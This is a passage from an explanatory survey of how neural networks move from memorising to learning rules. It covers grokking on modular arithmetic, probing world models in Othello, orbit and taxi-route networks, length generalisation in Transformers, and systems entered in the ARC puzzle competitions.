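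Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on one-layer Transformers adding modulo 113:

- **Cost.** Networks trained on random answers, which they could only store, needed larger weights for the same output as the number of examples grew. Networks that used almost only the rule did not.
- **Reversal.** A network that had learned the rule from the full dataset went back to storing answers when training continued on a small enough part of it. Held-out accuracy then fell sharply, from nearly perfect to nearly zero, around the critical size. They call this ungrokking.
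- **Strength of weight decay.** The reversal happened at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, as expected if only the relative cost of the two mechanisms matters.
- **Partial jumps.** Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture. At least 6 of 200 runs did so, one of them at 83% held-out accuracy.

The reversal is the most striking result. The network stopped using a correct rule only because its training set had shrunk, even though all the remaining examples still fit the rule. Varma and colleagues found the same pattern on further tasks. The partial jumps are weaker evidence, since the theory allowed them but did not require them.

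A rule that needs only small weights may not be correct or short. The usual penalties favoured a worse network over Lan and colleagues' exact counter because the counter needed large weights. Grokking with weight decay depends on a rule that small weights can express, and the trigonometric method seems to be one.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, because grokking also happens without weight decay, as in the best-known run of Power and colleagues. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker preference. They also do not explain why the rule forms more slowly than the stored answers.

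### Other causes of the same curve

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay before a network generalises to the size of its initial weights. Training loss is low for all sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only within a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights fits its examples quickly but generalises only after weight decay has brought the weights into that range. By changing the size of the weights, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. Varma and colleagues think large initial weights are another way to make the general solution slow to learn, but not the cause of the delay in their own arithmetic tasks.

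Another account starts from the kernel view of training, in which the measure of similarity stays fixed. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) summarises a hypothesis by Kumar and colleagues that a network first learns mostly slowly varying patterns, which it can fit with nearly fixed features, and generalises only when its features begin to change. Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the delay to a difference between the frequencies in the training and test data.

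Rounding errors can explain why some networks trained without weight decay never move from stored answers to a rule. As the outputs grow, the computer may round the probability of the right answer to exactly 1, after which that example stops contributing to the slope. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports runs in which grokking began and then stopped abruptly for this reason. This helps reconcile Power and colleagues' best-known run with those of Nanda and colleagues, who saw no grokking without weight decay or some other restraint.

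Even models with no internal procedure to discover can show the same curve. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, and Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in linear regression with weight decay. They could lengthen or eliminate the delay by changing the training settings. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. A late jump in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has found a program. For addition, researchers proved that it had by reading and altering the network's weights.

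Small networks can learn a rule without first storing the answers. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained Transformers of many sizes on half of a division table and measured how long each took to generalise, and separately how long each took to memorise the same number of random answers. Memorising took about 37 passes through the data when the answers filled a tenth of the model's estimated capacity, and about 3,100 when they filled half. Small models often generalised without delay, even when they had room to store every answer, because memorising the answers would have taken them longer than learning the rule. Larger models memorise faster, and consistent grokking (generalising long after memorising) began near the size at which memorising became faster than generalising, though not exactly there.

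Song and Ye then predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no model of any size would grok consistently. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. On this account, grokking happens when the network stores the answers before it learns the rule, and with enough data it can learn the rule first.

### Similar transitions in language models

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they don't keep repeating examples long after fitting them perfectly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of them on datasets of increasing size for *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). The models memorised until they had filled their capacity, about 3.6 bits per weight, and then memorised less as they began to generalise. Morris and colleagues call this grokking, but they compared datasets of different sizes, so the result resembles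 the critical dataset size more than a late jump within one run. Song and Ye's small models show that a network can generalise well before its capacity is full.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, a model with seven billion weights that sends each input through only some of its parts. The loss on different groups of training texts settled at different times, and scores on related test questions improved some time later, so there was no single jump. After the loss had settled, the model sent related texts along increasingly similar routes.

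A model's low loss on a text it has seen once, or not yet seen, is weak evidence that it has stored the text. Li and colleagues attribute some of the low loss to the model combining what it has learned elsewhere. They also fine-tuned each copy of the model before testing it. According to a later study, this makes it unclear whether the original training alone produced the gains.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models of 35 to 130 million weights and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They separated pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from pairs whose key phrase had not. For five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar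 phrases 100 to 900 training steps before they reached it on the unfamiliar ones. Most of the fall in the number of bits needed to encode the unfamiliar phrases came during this lag.

The lag is much smaller than the thousandfold delay in the division table. Muckatira and colleagues started with 67 sets of sentence pairs. They excluded 46 because the models learned them too early or never learned them well, and 15 more for practical reasons. Of the six that remained, one showed no lag. Random divisions of the same size did not reproduce the lags, but there could still be a simpler cause, since familiar phrases may contain more common words, which models tend to learn sooner. The models had also been trained on other sentences that follow the same grammatical rules. These studies make it plausible that models shift gradually from particular phrases to general patterns, but nobody has identified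 a rule in these models' weights the way Nanda and colleagues did for addition.

### Training as a search for programs

In January 2026, Furman used the addition network as a leading example for his hypothesis that training is a workable search for simple programs. He uses "program" to mean a mechanism made of small pieces, each depending on only a few inputs. A lookup table doesn't qualify, because it treats the whole input at once. He does not claim that gradient descent tries programs one by one.

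To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε, a broad class of methods needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/r) adjustable numbers, where r measures smoothness. With 100 inputs, r = 2 and an error of 0.1, that is 10^50. Networks handle millions of inputs with far fewer weights than this, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Furman proposes that this structure is composition. If a small circuit can compute a function, a network of moderate size can too. Deep networks can also compactly represent some functions, built up in many steps, that shallow networks can represent only if they are exponentially large.

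A network that can store random labels but generalises from real ones must favour some exact fits over others. A preference for simple programs would explain both outcomes, since no short program produces random labels. It would also explain why larger networks often generalise better, because they can search more possible solutions while the preference steers them towards simple ones.

When researchers have worked out how a network operates, they have often found reusable parts. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced how an image network recognises cars. Units for edges and curves feed units for windows, wheels and car bodies, which feed a unit for cars. The network uses the same edge detectors to recognise many other objects. Separately trained networks, even ones with different architectures, also tend to develop similar internal representations, as one would expect if few good programs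 exist for a task.

Each step is open to doubt. Furman acknowledges that the limit on approximation shows only that the target must have structure, not that the structure is composition. Separately trained networks might resemble one another because they learned from similar data. And most networks look far messier inside than the addition network. Furman answers this last objection by citing an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running video games. The methods failed to reveal how the chip was organised, even though it was executing programs. This shows that a messy-looking system can contain a hidden program, but it gives no reason to think that a particular messy network contains one.

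### Two gaps in the hypothesis

Furman names two problems he has not solved. The first is what a program is in a space of continuous weights. Programs are discrete, so replacing a plus with a minus gives a different program, whereas a network's outputs change smoothly as its weights do. On a path between two networks that run different programs, there is no obvious point where one program ends and the other begins.

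Defining a program by its outputs does not separate a complete list of sums from the trigonometric method, which Furman wants to count as different programs, because the two give identical answers on a finite table. During grokking, a network can contain both kinds of program at once. The addition network held stored answers and a growing rule from step 1,400 to step 9,400, and some of Varma and colleagues' networks still had a mixture when training ended.

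Furman looks for an answer in directions along which the weights can move without changing the output. For example, if a unit never switches on, its outgoing weights have no effect, and the network behaves like a smaller one. Such redundancy, which singular learning theory studies, could give weights with a smooth geometry something like discrete structure. Furman offers this as a lead, without a definition.

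The second problem is explaining how gradient descent finds the program. Even the fastest known approximations to Solomonoff's predictor take exponential time. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at its current position, and the loss does not include program length. Furman suggests that the way weights translate into functions may place simple programs on the path to more complex ones that share their parts, so training could build a program gradually.

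The addition network fits this picture, because its rule grew steadily for 8,000 steps before the jump. Parity also has a short program but does not fit, because the slope usually contains almost no information about which bits matter. Any account of the search must explain why gradient descent reaches some short programs and misses others, and why the functions people care about tend to be reachable. Furman accepts that the second question is partly about the world.

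### Simple programs or simple functions

One commenter objected that a trained network is a program in the usual technical sense, and that all networks of one architecture have the same length when written out in full. Generalisation to new cases depends on the function computed, so a list and a trigonometric method with the same outputs generalise equally well. The hypothesis would then reduce to the claim that networks prefer simple functions, which measurements on random and trained networks already support in some settings.

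Furman replied that there is a level between the weights and the function, the effective program. A function is simple if some short program computes it, but gradient descent has no access to that program and can only adjust the network's current implementation. Two networks with the same outputs can have different gradients, so further training may change them in different ways.

The grokking results support this reply about training. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the addition network's training and test losses hardly changed, but its mechanism did, and the mechanism explains what happened next. The commenter is still right that accuracy depends only on the function. "Simple function" is enough to describe the result of training, but explaining how the network reached that result also requires the mechanism.

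The same commenter doubted that networks prefer solutions only for their simplicity, because architecture and data preparation also affect how well networks generalise. Another commenter, with a background in program synthesis, found the hypothesis nearly obvious once Furman had clarified it. He expected networks to resemble programs produced by simulated evolution, with many reusable parts, some odd connections, and a solution that is fairly simple but not the simplest. A hypothesis that loose would be hard to refute, so testing it would require specifying in advance which programs training should and should not find.

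### From one table to other tasks

Experiments on arithmetic tables show that gradient descent can construct an exact procedure from examples alone. When weight decay is used, they also support a tested explanation for why that procedure replaces the stored answers. They can't show how often this happens elsewhere, because the tables were small and mostly free of errors, and experimenters often chose the amount of data to make the delay before generalisation visible. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation assumes only two kinds of solution, with nothing in between. A language model has many mechanisms for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, which differ in how large their weights must be and how quickly they are learned.

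The learned rule is also narrower than its Python counterpart. The expression `(a+b)%113` works for any two whole numbers, but the network has only 113 number symbols and cannot take 114 as input. It was tested on entries left out of a finite table during training, so its success does not show whether it could handle longer numbers or another modulus.

To count how often networks learn rules, researchers would have to reverse-engineer many networks trained on ordinary tasks. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to reverse-engineer a single layer, and their measurements apply only to small networks trained on modular addition. For larger models, researchers mostly have to rely on less complete tests.

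## Tests of whether large models have learned the intended structure

Researchers test whether a model has captured some known structure behind its training data, such as the rules of a game, a street map or a law of physics. They rely on these tests because they can't yet work out a whole language model's procedure from its weights, although they did this for the small addition network. The structure usually includes a state, which is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. In a board game, the state is the position on the board, even if the model has only received lists of moves.

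Four kinds of test are common, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What researchers do | How a model can pass without the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read-out | Train a small second model, called a probe, to predict the state from the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute) | The probe may work out the state itself, or the input may give most of it away |
| Editing | Change the activations so that the probe reports a different state, and check whether the model's answers change to match | The state may feed a collection of partial rules |
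| Reuse | Train the model further on a few examples of a new task that depends on the same state | The new task may need only part of the state |
| Range | Test the model on cases unlike those in training | A shortcut may happen to work on those cases too |

Divisibility by 3 illustrates how a network can pass one test and fail the next. Suppose a network trained on the numbers from 1 to 20 computes each number's remainder but takes its answers from a stored list. A probe can read the remainder, but editing it doesn't change the answers. If the answers do depend on the remainder, editing it changes them, but the network might still memorise a new list when retrained to pick out numbers with a remainder of 1. If the network looks up remainders in a table of the first twenty numbers, it fails at 21 however it uses them. The tests are only roughly ordered, since a network could handle every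 larger number and still memorise a new list when retrained.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move turns over the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the mover's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer Transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data represented each move as one of 60 symbols, which did not show which squares are neighbours. The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the experimenters left out of the training set every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not just memorised games.

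A two-layer probe misclassified 1.7% of squares using the trained network's activations and about 26% using an untrained network's. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one disc, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On 1,000 boards that legal play can never reach, the predictions contained 0.06 errors on average, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The network therefore used its representation of the board to predict moves, even on boards unlike any in training.

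Simpler probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, misread more than 20% of the squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced this to the labels. The probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With labels of that kind, a simple probe read over 99% of the squares correctly, and adding one vector at each layer could edit the network's internal board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support from seven families of language model.

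### What the input already gives away

A probe's score means little unless we know how well someone could guess the state without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of a predictor that gets only a crude description of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The useful figure is

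(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the crude description records who placed each disc and ignores all later flips. That alone gets 80% of the squares right. Garg applied the same check to well-known claims about language models, mostly the Llama-2 family from 2023:

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (simple probe) | 80% | 74% |
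| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (simple probe) | 81% | 99% |
| Whether a translation is correct, after training on statements that compare numbers | 49% | 97% |
| A user's age, gender, education or social status, from role-played conversations | 92–98% | 94–98% |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (share of variation explained) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |

The Othello result holds up when the probe classifies pieces as "mine" or "theirs". The result on truth also holds up, because a probe that had learned only the wording of number comparisons could not use it to judge translations. The probes for user attributes show very little, since the conversations were written to reveal those attributes. The probes for New York may have detected only borough names and street numbers.

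### Rules in pieces

Even when a network represents the Othello board accurately, it remains unclear how it gets from the board to the legal moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe each unit with a decision tree, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions such as "does the opponent hold D1?". For 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in the unit's activity.

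Singh and colleagues then switched off the units that their trees linked to one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to H3 legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of the positions where another pattern did. The units do what the trees describe, but in most positions other parts of the network compensated for their loss.

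A program that finds legal moves would have one loop that checks all eight directions from any square. The network has separate units for particular squares and lines, as expected of a circuit without loops.

Language models do arithmetic in a similarly piecemeal way when they answer immediately. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They restricted the main analysis to numbers up to 1,000, which Llama3-8B treats as single symbols. To find which parts of a model matter, they replaced a part's activity with its activity on a different calculation and measured how far the answer shifted. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough.

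Most of these units respond to a rough pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. One, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to some such pattern. Together, the units can identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. If one unit raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those of answers that end in 8, and a third those of answers from 140 to 160, only 158 has its score raised by all three.

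The small addition network also sums contributions, one from each of its five waves, but each wave follows the same formula for every pair of numbers. The units in Llama3-8B cover different parts of the table, and about 45% of the units important for each operation are used only for that operation. Llama3-8B's method is shorter than a list of every answer but far longer than the Python expression `a-b`. It also gives no reason to expect correct answers for numbers outside the ranges that the units cover.

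In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that gradient descent generally produces such arrangements, which they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with several unconnected pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be independent affect one another.

Their comparison uses small networks that draw a picture by computing the shade of each point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Others learned by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. An evolved network and a trained one could draw practically the same skull. Changing a single weight in the evolved network might open the skull's mouth and leave the rest intact, while such changes in the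 trained network distorted the picture in ways unrelated to its parts. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as two representations that match on every observed output but differ once someone intervenes.

This comparison is weak evidence about large models, because each trained network had to reproduce only one picture and its task did not reward a separate control for the mouth. The evolved networks came from a long line of different pictures, and visitors may have favoured ancestors that varied in sensible ways. A language model's training data is also varied, which might encourage reusable parts. The comparison does show that networks can produce the same perfect output with very different internal organisation, which is why researchers also test whether a model can reuse what it has learned.

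### Orbits without a force law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for many other phenomena. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned that force. They trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

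They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where the m's are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The network's forces were poor, even for our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues also ran a search for short formulas that matched the predicted forces. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, one of them cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and never Newton's law.

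As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a nearest-neighbour rule, one of the simplest learners, which averages the two closest stored cases. The same formula search recovered Newton's law from the rule's predictions on all five samples. The rule succeeded where the large network failed because its input already consisted of the right quantities.

Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 labelled move sequences, and checked whether it gave the same label to other sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, a Transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71.

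Othello training did help with more natural questions. On the new task of telling which colour had more discs on the board, the Transformer with Othello training was right 96% of the time, against 75% for the one without. When it made mistakes, it tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. It had been trained only to give legal moves, and two boards with the same legal moves needed the same answer, at least for one move, so the network may have learned the part of the state that its task required.

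Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network's weights, and a simple probe of its activations predicted forces that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones on 50 unfamiliar test sets. After full retraining, the correlation was 0.05. All the retraining examples had the same star mass, and the units that changed most lost information about speed and distance. In a separate test on simulated supernovae, retraining made it appear that a network had learned the simulation, with a correlation of 0.71, although the original network had not.

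Retraining is therefore an unreliable way to find out what a network already contains. But the reply shows only that the orbit network passes the read-out test. A probe could read the force from the network's activations, but further training did not make use of it. The probe's predictions were off by 24.5% on average, so the network's force law, if it had one, was approximate.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept the failure and look for its causes. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals are neighbours. It learned this imperfectly, and the best simple probe explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. In smaller experiments, when the number of intervals doubled, the network needed about 2.2 times as much training data to learn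 an equally good map of positions.

Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some random noise added during training so that small errors would not build up. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the measurements of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two positions, the force was almost perfectly readable, and the ellipse less so. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step Δt

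next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

and the acceleration comes from the force. They are too few to fit an ellipse by its shape alone.

The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than the one with two. So the restriction on the input favoured Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses, and not the training objective. This fits the view that the preference among hypotheses matters most. However, Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits and only read-out tests, so they have not shown that the two-position network would reuse its forces on a new task.

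### Street maps and detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested behaviour directly in an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained Transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, such as "east, north, north". The true map had 4,580 intersections. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and a network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. A probe could identify the current intersection from that network's activations 91% of the time.

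Predicting legal next steps is weak evidence that a network has learned the intended structure. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. Because columns are rarely full, a player who picks them at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without knowing anything about the board. A better test compares whole continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection, the network should accept the same onward routes after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test, where a perfect score is 1.

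The consequences appeared when the experimenters forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones:

| Trained on | Valid routes without detours | With 1% of turns replaced | With 10% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the directions of the network trained on random walks still contained streets with impossible orientations. A reconstruction from the true map with the same rate of random errors was much cleaner. Training data made the same difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games could handle moves forced on it, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games and shortest routes cover few of the possible situations, which leaves many wrong models of the game or the city consistent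 with them.

### Which algorithms Transformers carry to longer inputs

Longer inputs are a convenient way to test a model outside its training range, because the rule stays the same. Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tested Transformers trained on short inputs. On longer inputs, the models could often continue counting, sort a list or copy a string without repeated symbols, but they usually failed at parity, addition in its ordinary written form and copying strings with repeats.

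Zhou and colleagues explain the difference with a programming language called RASP, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed in 2021 to match what a Transformer's layers do. One of its operations selects earlier positions that meet a condition and averages the values found there, which is what attention does. Another applies a function at each position separately. Zhou and colleagues use a restricted version, RASP-L, which forbids most arithmetic on position numbers. They conjecture that a Transformer will tend to handle longer inputs under three conditions:

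- One Transformer could do the task correctly at every length.
- The task has a short RASP-L program.
- The training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter RASP-L program that fits them and goes wrong on longer inputs.

`x==3` violated the last condition until the examples included 6. If the conjecture is right, training a Transformer resembles a search for short programs in a language that suits the architecture.

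Tasks rank differently in that language than in Python. In Python, `2*sum(x)>len(x)` checks whether a list x of bits has a majority of ones. At 15 characters, it is nearly twice as long as the expression for parity. Yet majority is easy for a Transformer, because attention can average the bits and a later layer can compare the average with one half. The average helps far less with parity, because each additional 1 must reverse the answer but moves the average by only 0.001 in a string of 1,000 bits, and by less in a longer one.

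Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the idea for a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. They consider an idealised learner that selects simple Transformers to fit inputs of increasing length. If the task has a C-RASP program, the learner eventually settles on a Transformer that also works on longer inputs. Such a program exists for majority but not for parity. In their experiments, Transformers largely succeeded at greater lengths on tasks with a C-RASP program and failed on those without one, even among tasks that a very simple machine can do.

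Training inputs may need to be very long before a model generalises to longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP in general, the necessary training length grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. For a restricted part of the language, which matches Transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, an exponential length is enough. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) had already given a calculable limit on the training length for some two-layer programs, which rises steeply with the number of attention heads. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account available and proves that, for restricted versions, the number of examples needed is exponential in the size of the shortest expression.

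The counting bound covers only new cases from the same source, and the number of examples it requires grows in proportion to the length of the expression. The guarantee for longer inputs requires many more examples, which makes brevity more valuable. If each additional symbol doubled the number of examples, an expression with ten more symbols would need about a thousand times as many.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes the conjecture, arguing that a short RASP program may exist without being easy to learn, because a large Transformer with random weights mixes many computations at once. Its theory predicts that some ordinary Transformers can learn the parity of a whole string, even though parity has no short RASP-L program. This prediction concerns learning at a given length, so it does not necessarily contradict the failures on longer strings.

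The choice of language carries a further risk, because a language adjusted to known results can make the successes look simple, much as the contrived function `t` made a memorised list look short. Zhou and colleagues left out arithmetic on positions because they expected it to prevent success at greater lengths. C-RASP is defined exactly, which lets researchers work out predictions before training anything, so it provides the best evidence so far that program length and network behaviour are connected.

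### One pass, written steps and code

Most of these results describe what a network does in one pass through its layers. A language model that writes out intermediate steps also has a loop, which makes parity easy in principle because each step requires only the next digit and the running answer.

The remaining difficulty is finding the right place in a growing text. Zhou and colleagues changed how they wrote out parity and addition, for instance by labelling each position with a marker, so that every step had a short RASP-L program. They report the first strong success on either task for Transformers trained from scratch and tested on inputs longer than those in training. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) generalises the method. Each written step copies the previous one with a small change, the way a Turing machine alters its tape, and a short RASP program can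 do this on most random inputs. The program can fail when passages repeat, because it finds its place by matching the last few symbols.

Recent theory covers more of what such reasoning requires. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves a guarantee for an extended language, C*-RASP. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the learners behind these guarantees can also encounter a growing vocabulary, such as new names for objects. Both results still assume an idealised learner rather than gradient descent.

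A model that runs code can leave the repeated steps of a calculation to the computer. To multiply two thirty-digit numbers, it only has to copy them correctly into a line of Python. A right answer is then little evidence that the weights contain a method for multiplication, and the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found are a poor guide to how well a model with a Python interpreter can calculate. The range test now tests the program that the model wrote, which may itself be spurious.

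A model that reasons in writing can still miss the intended rule. Vafa and colleagues gave three commercial reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times, with the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt described the numbers only as "outcomes". Within one solar system the masses are constant, so the force is a single constant divided by x² + y², and a formula search could fit this rule from the ten values. Most of the models' predictions were poor. But the test used only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three. Outsiders also can't read or edit the activations of such commercial models, so they can only test behaviour.

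Conclusions about language models have also become outdated quickly. In 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster asked models to keep track of objects moved between boxes. Models trained only on text failed completely, even with 175 billion weights, and the first to succeed had also been trained heavily on code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports success with fewer than a billion weights, using natural stories instead of artificial lists of boxes. The test's format may therefore explain part of the earlier failure.

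## What the ARC puzzle competitions show

The networks that predicted taxi routes and planetary orbits were trained on millions of examples of one structure. In contrast, each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) has its own rule, and the solver usually gets about three examples of it. Competitions have used these puzzles since 2020. Entries have included searches for explicit programs, networks of many sizes, and combinations of the two.

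### Why Chollet designed the puzzles

Chollet published ARC in 2019. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each puzzle has two or more pairs of coloured input and output grids, typically three pairs, and at least one further input grid without its output. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. One rule turns every input in a puzzle into its output, for instance "recolour the largest shape" or "extend each line until it meets a wall". The solver has two attempts at each missing output and must get every cell right. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

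The puzzles' design follows from Chollet's view that networks generalise by interpolating between examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that stored answers don't help because each puzzle has a different rule, and that three examples are too few for a network that needs a lot of data to learn a rule. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. A learner should therefore fail if it blends the answers to similar examples and succeed if it finds the rule, provided it has not trained on many other puzzles with similar rules. If it has, it may be able to interpolate between those puzzles instead of between the examples in one puzzle.

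The counting bound gives no guarantee from three examples. But large grids help a good deal in practice, because few wrong programs reproduce several hundred cells by accident.

Program search dominated at first. The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and most entries over the next three years worked similarly. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize, with over $1 million in prizes and a grand prize for an open-source system that reached 85%. They argued that larger language models alone would not reach that score, and that using a network to guide a search for programs was more promising.

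The best result that year, 53.5%, came from test-time training instead. In this method, a network already trained on many puzzles briefly adjusts its weights on a new puzzle's examples, then answers without writing a program.

### Three small systems from 2025

The 2025 competition used a harder collection, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. The winning team, NVARC from NVIDIA, scored 24.03%. It trained a model of four billion weights on large numbers of synthetic puzzles, then applied test-time training.

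The three main awards for papers went to systems that differ more in how they represent a rule. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, evolves Python programs. A language model proposes programs, the system runs them on the puzzle's examples, and the model revises the more promising ones. The model then trains on the record of its own search. It can learn even from failed programs, because a program that gives the wrong outputs correctly solves a different puzzle, the one with those outputs. ARC Prize (2025) reports that SOAR scored up to 52% on the original puzzles without a hand-made programming language or a collection of solutions to learn from.

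The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, writes no code and has only seven million weights. It keeps a draft of the answer and a separate working memory. The same small network updates the memory several times, using the question, the draft and the memory itself, and then updates the draft. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds. The model scored 45% on the original puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

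Reusing the same weights gives the network a loop, which the circuits for divisibility by 3 lacked. But the loop may not explain the score. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small Transformer trained from scratch that reached 44% and 7% on the two collections without this recursive design.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 weights and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It starts from random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. The network must reproduce the puzzle's grids from a compact code. Training minimises an estimate of the bits needed for the code and the network, plus the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes. No penalty applies to the missing grid, so the network fills it in with whatever its short description of the other grids implies. CompressARC solved 20% of the original evaluation puzzles and 4%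 of ARC-AGI-2.

A network of this size could easily memorise a puzzle, since its 76,000 weights hold 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each, while seven grids of the largest size contain about 21,000. Its successes therefore depend on the preference for short descriptions and on the symmetries that Liao and Gu built into the architecture, such as treating all colours alike. Shaw and colleagues found that gradient descent missed the short solution for parity even when the objective rewarded it. Here, a suitable architecture let gradient descent find a working solution to a fifth of the puzzles.

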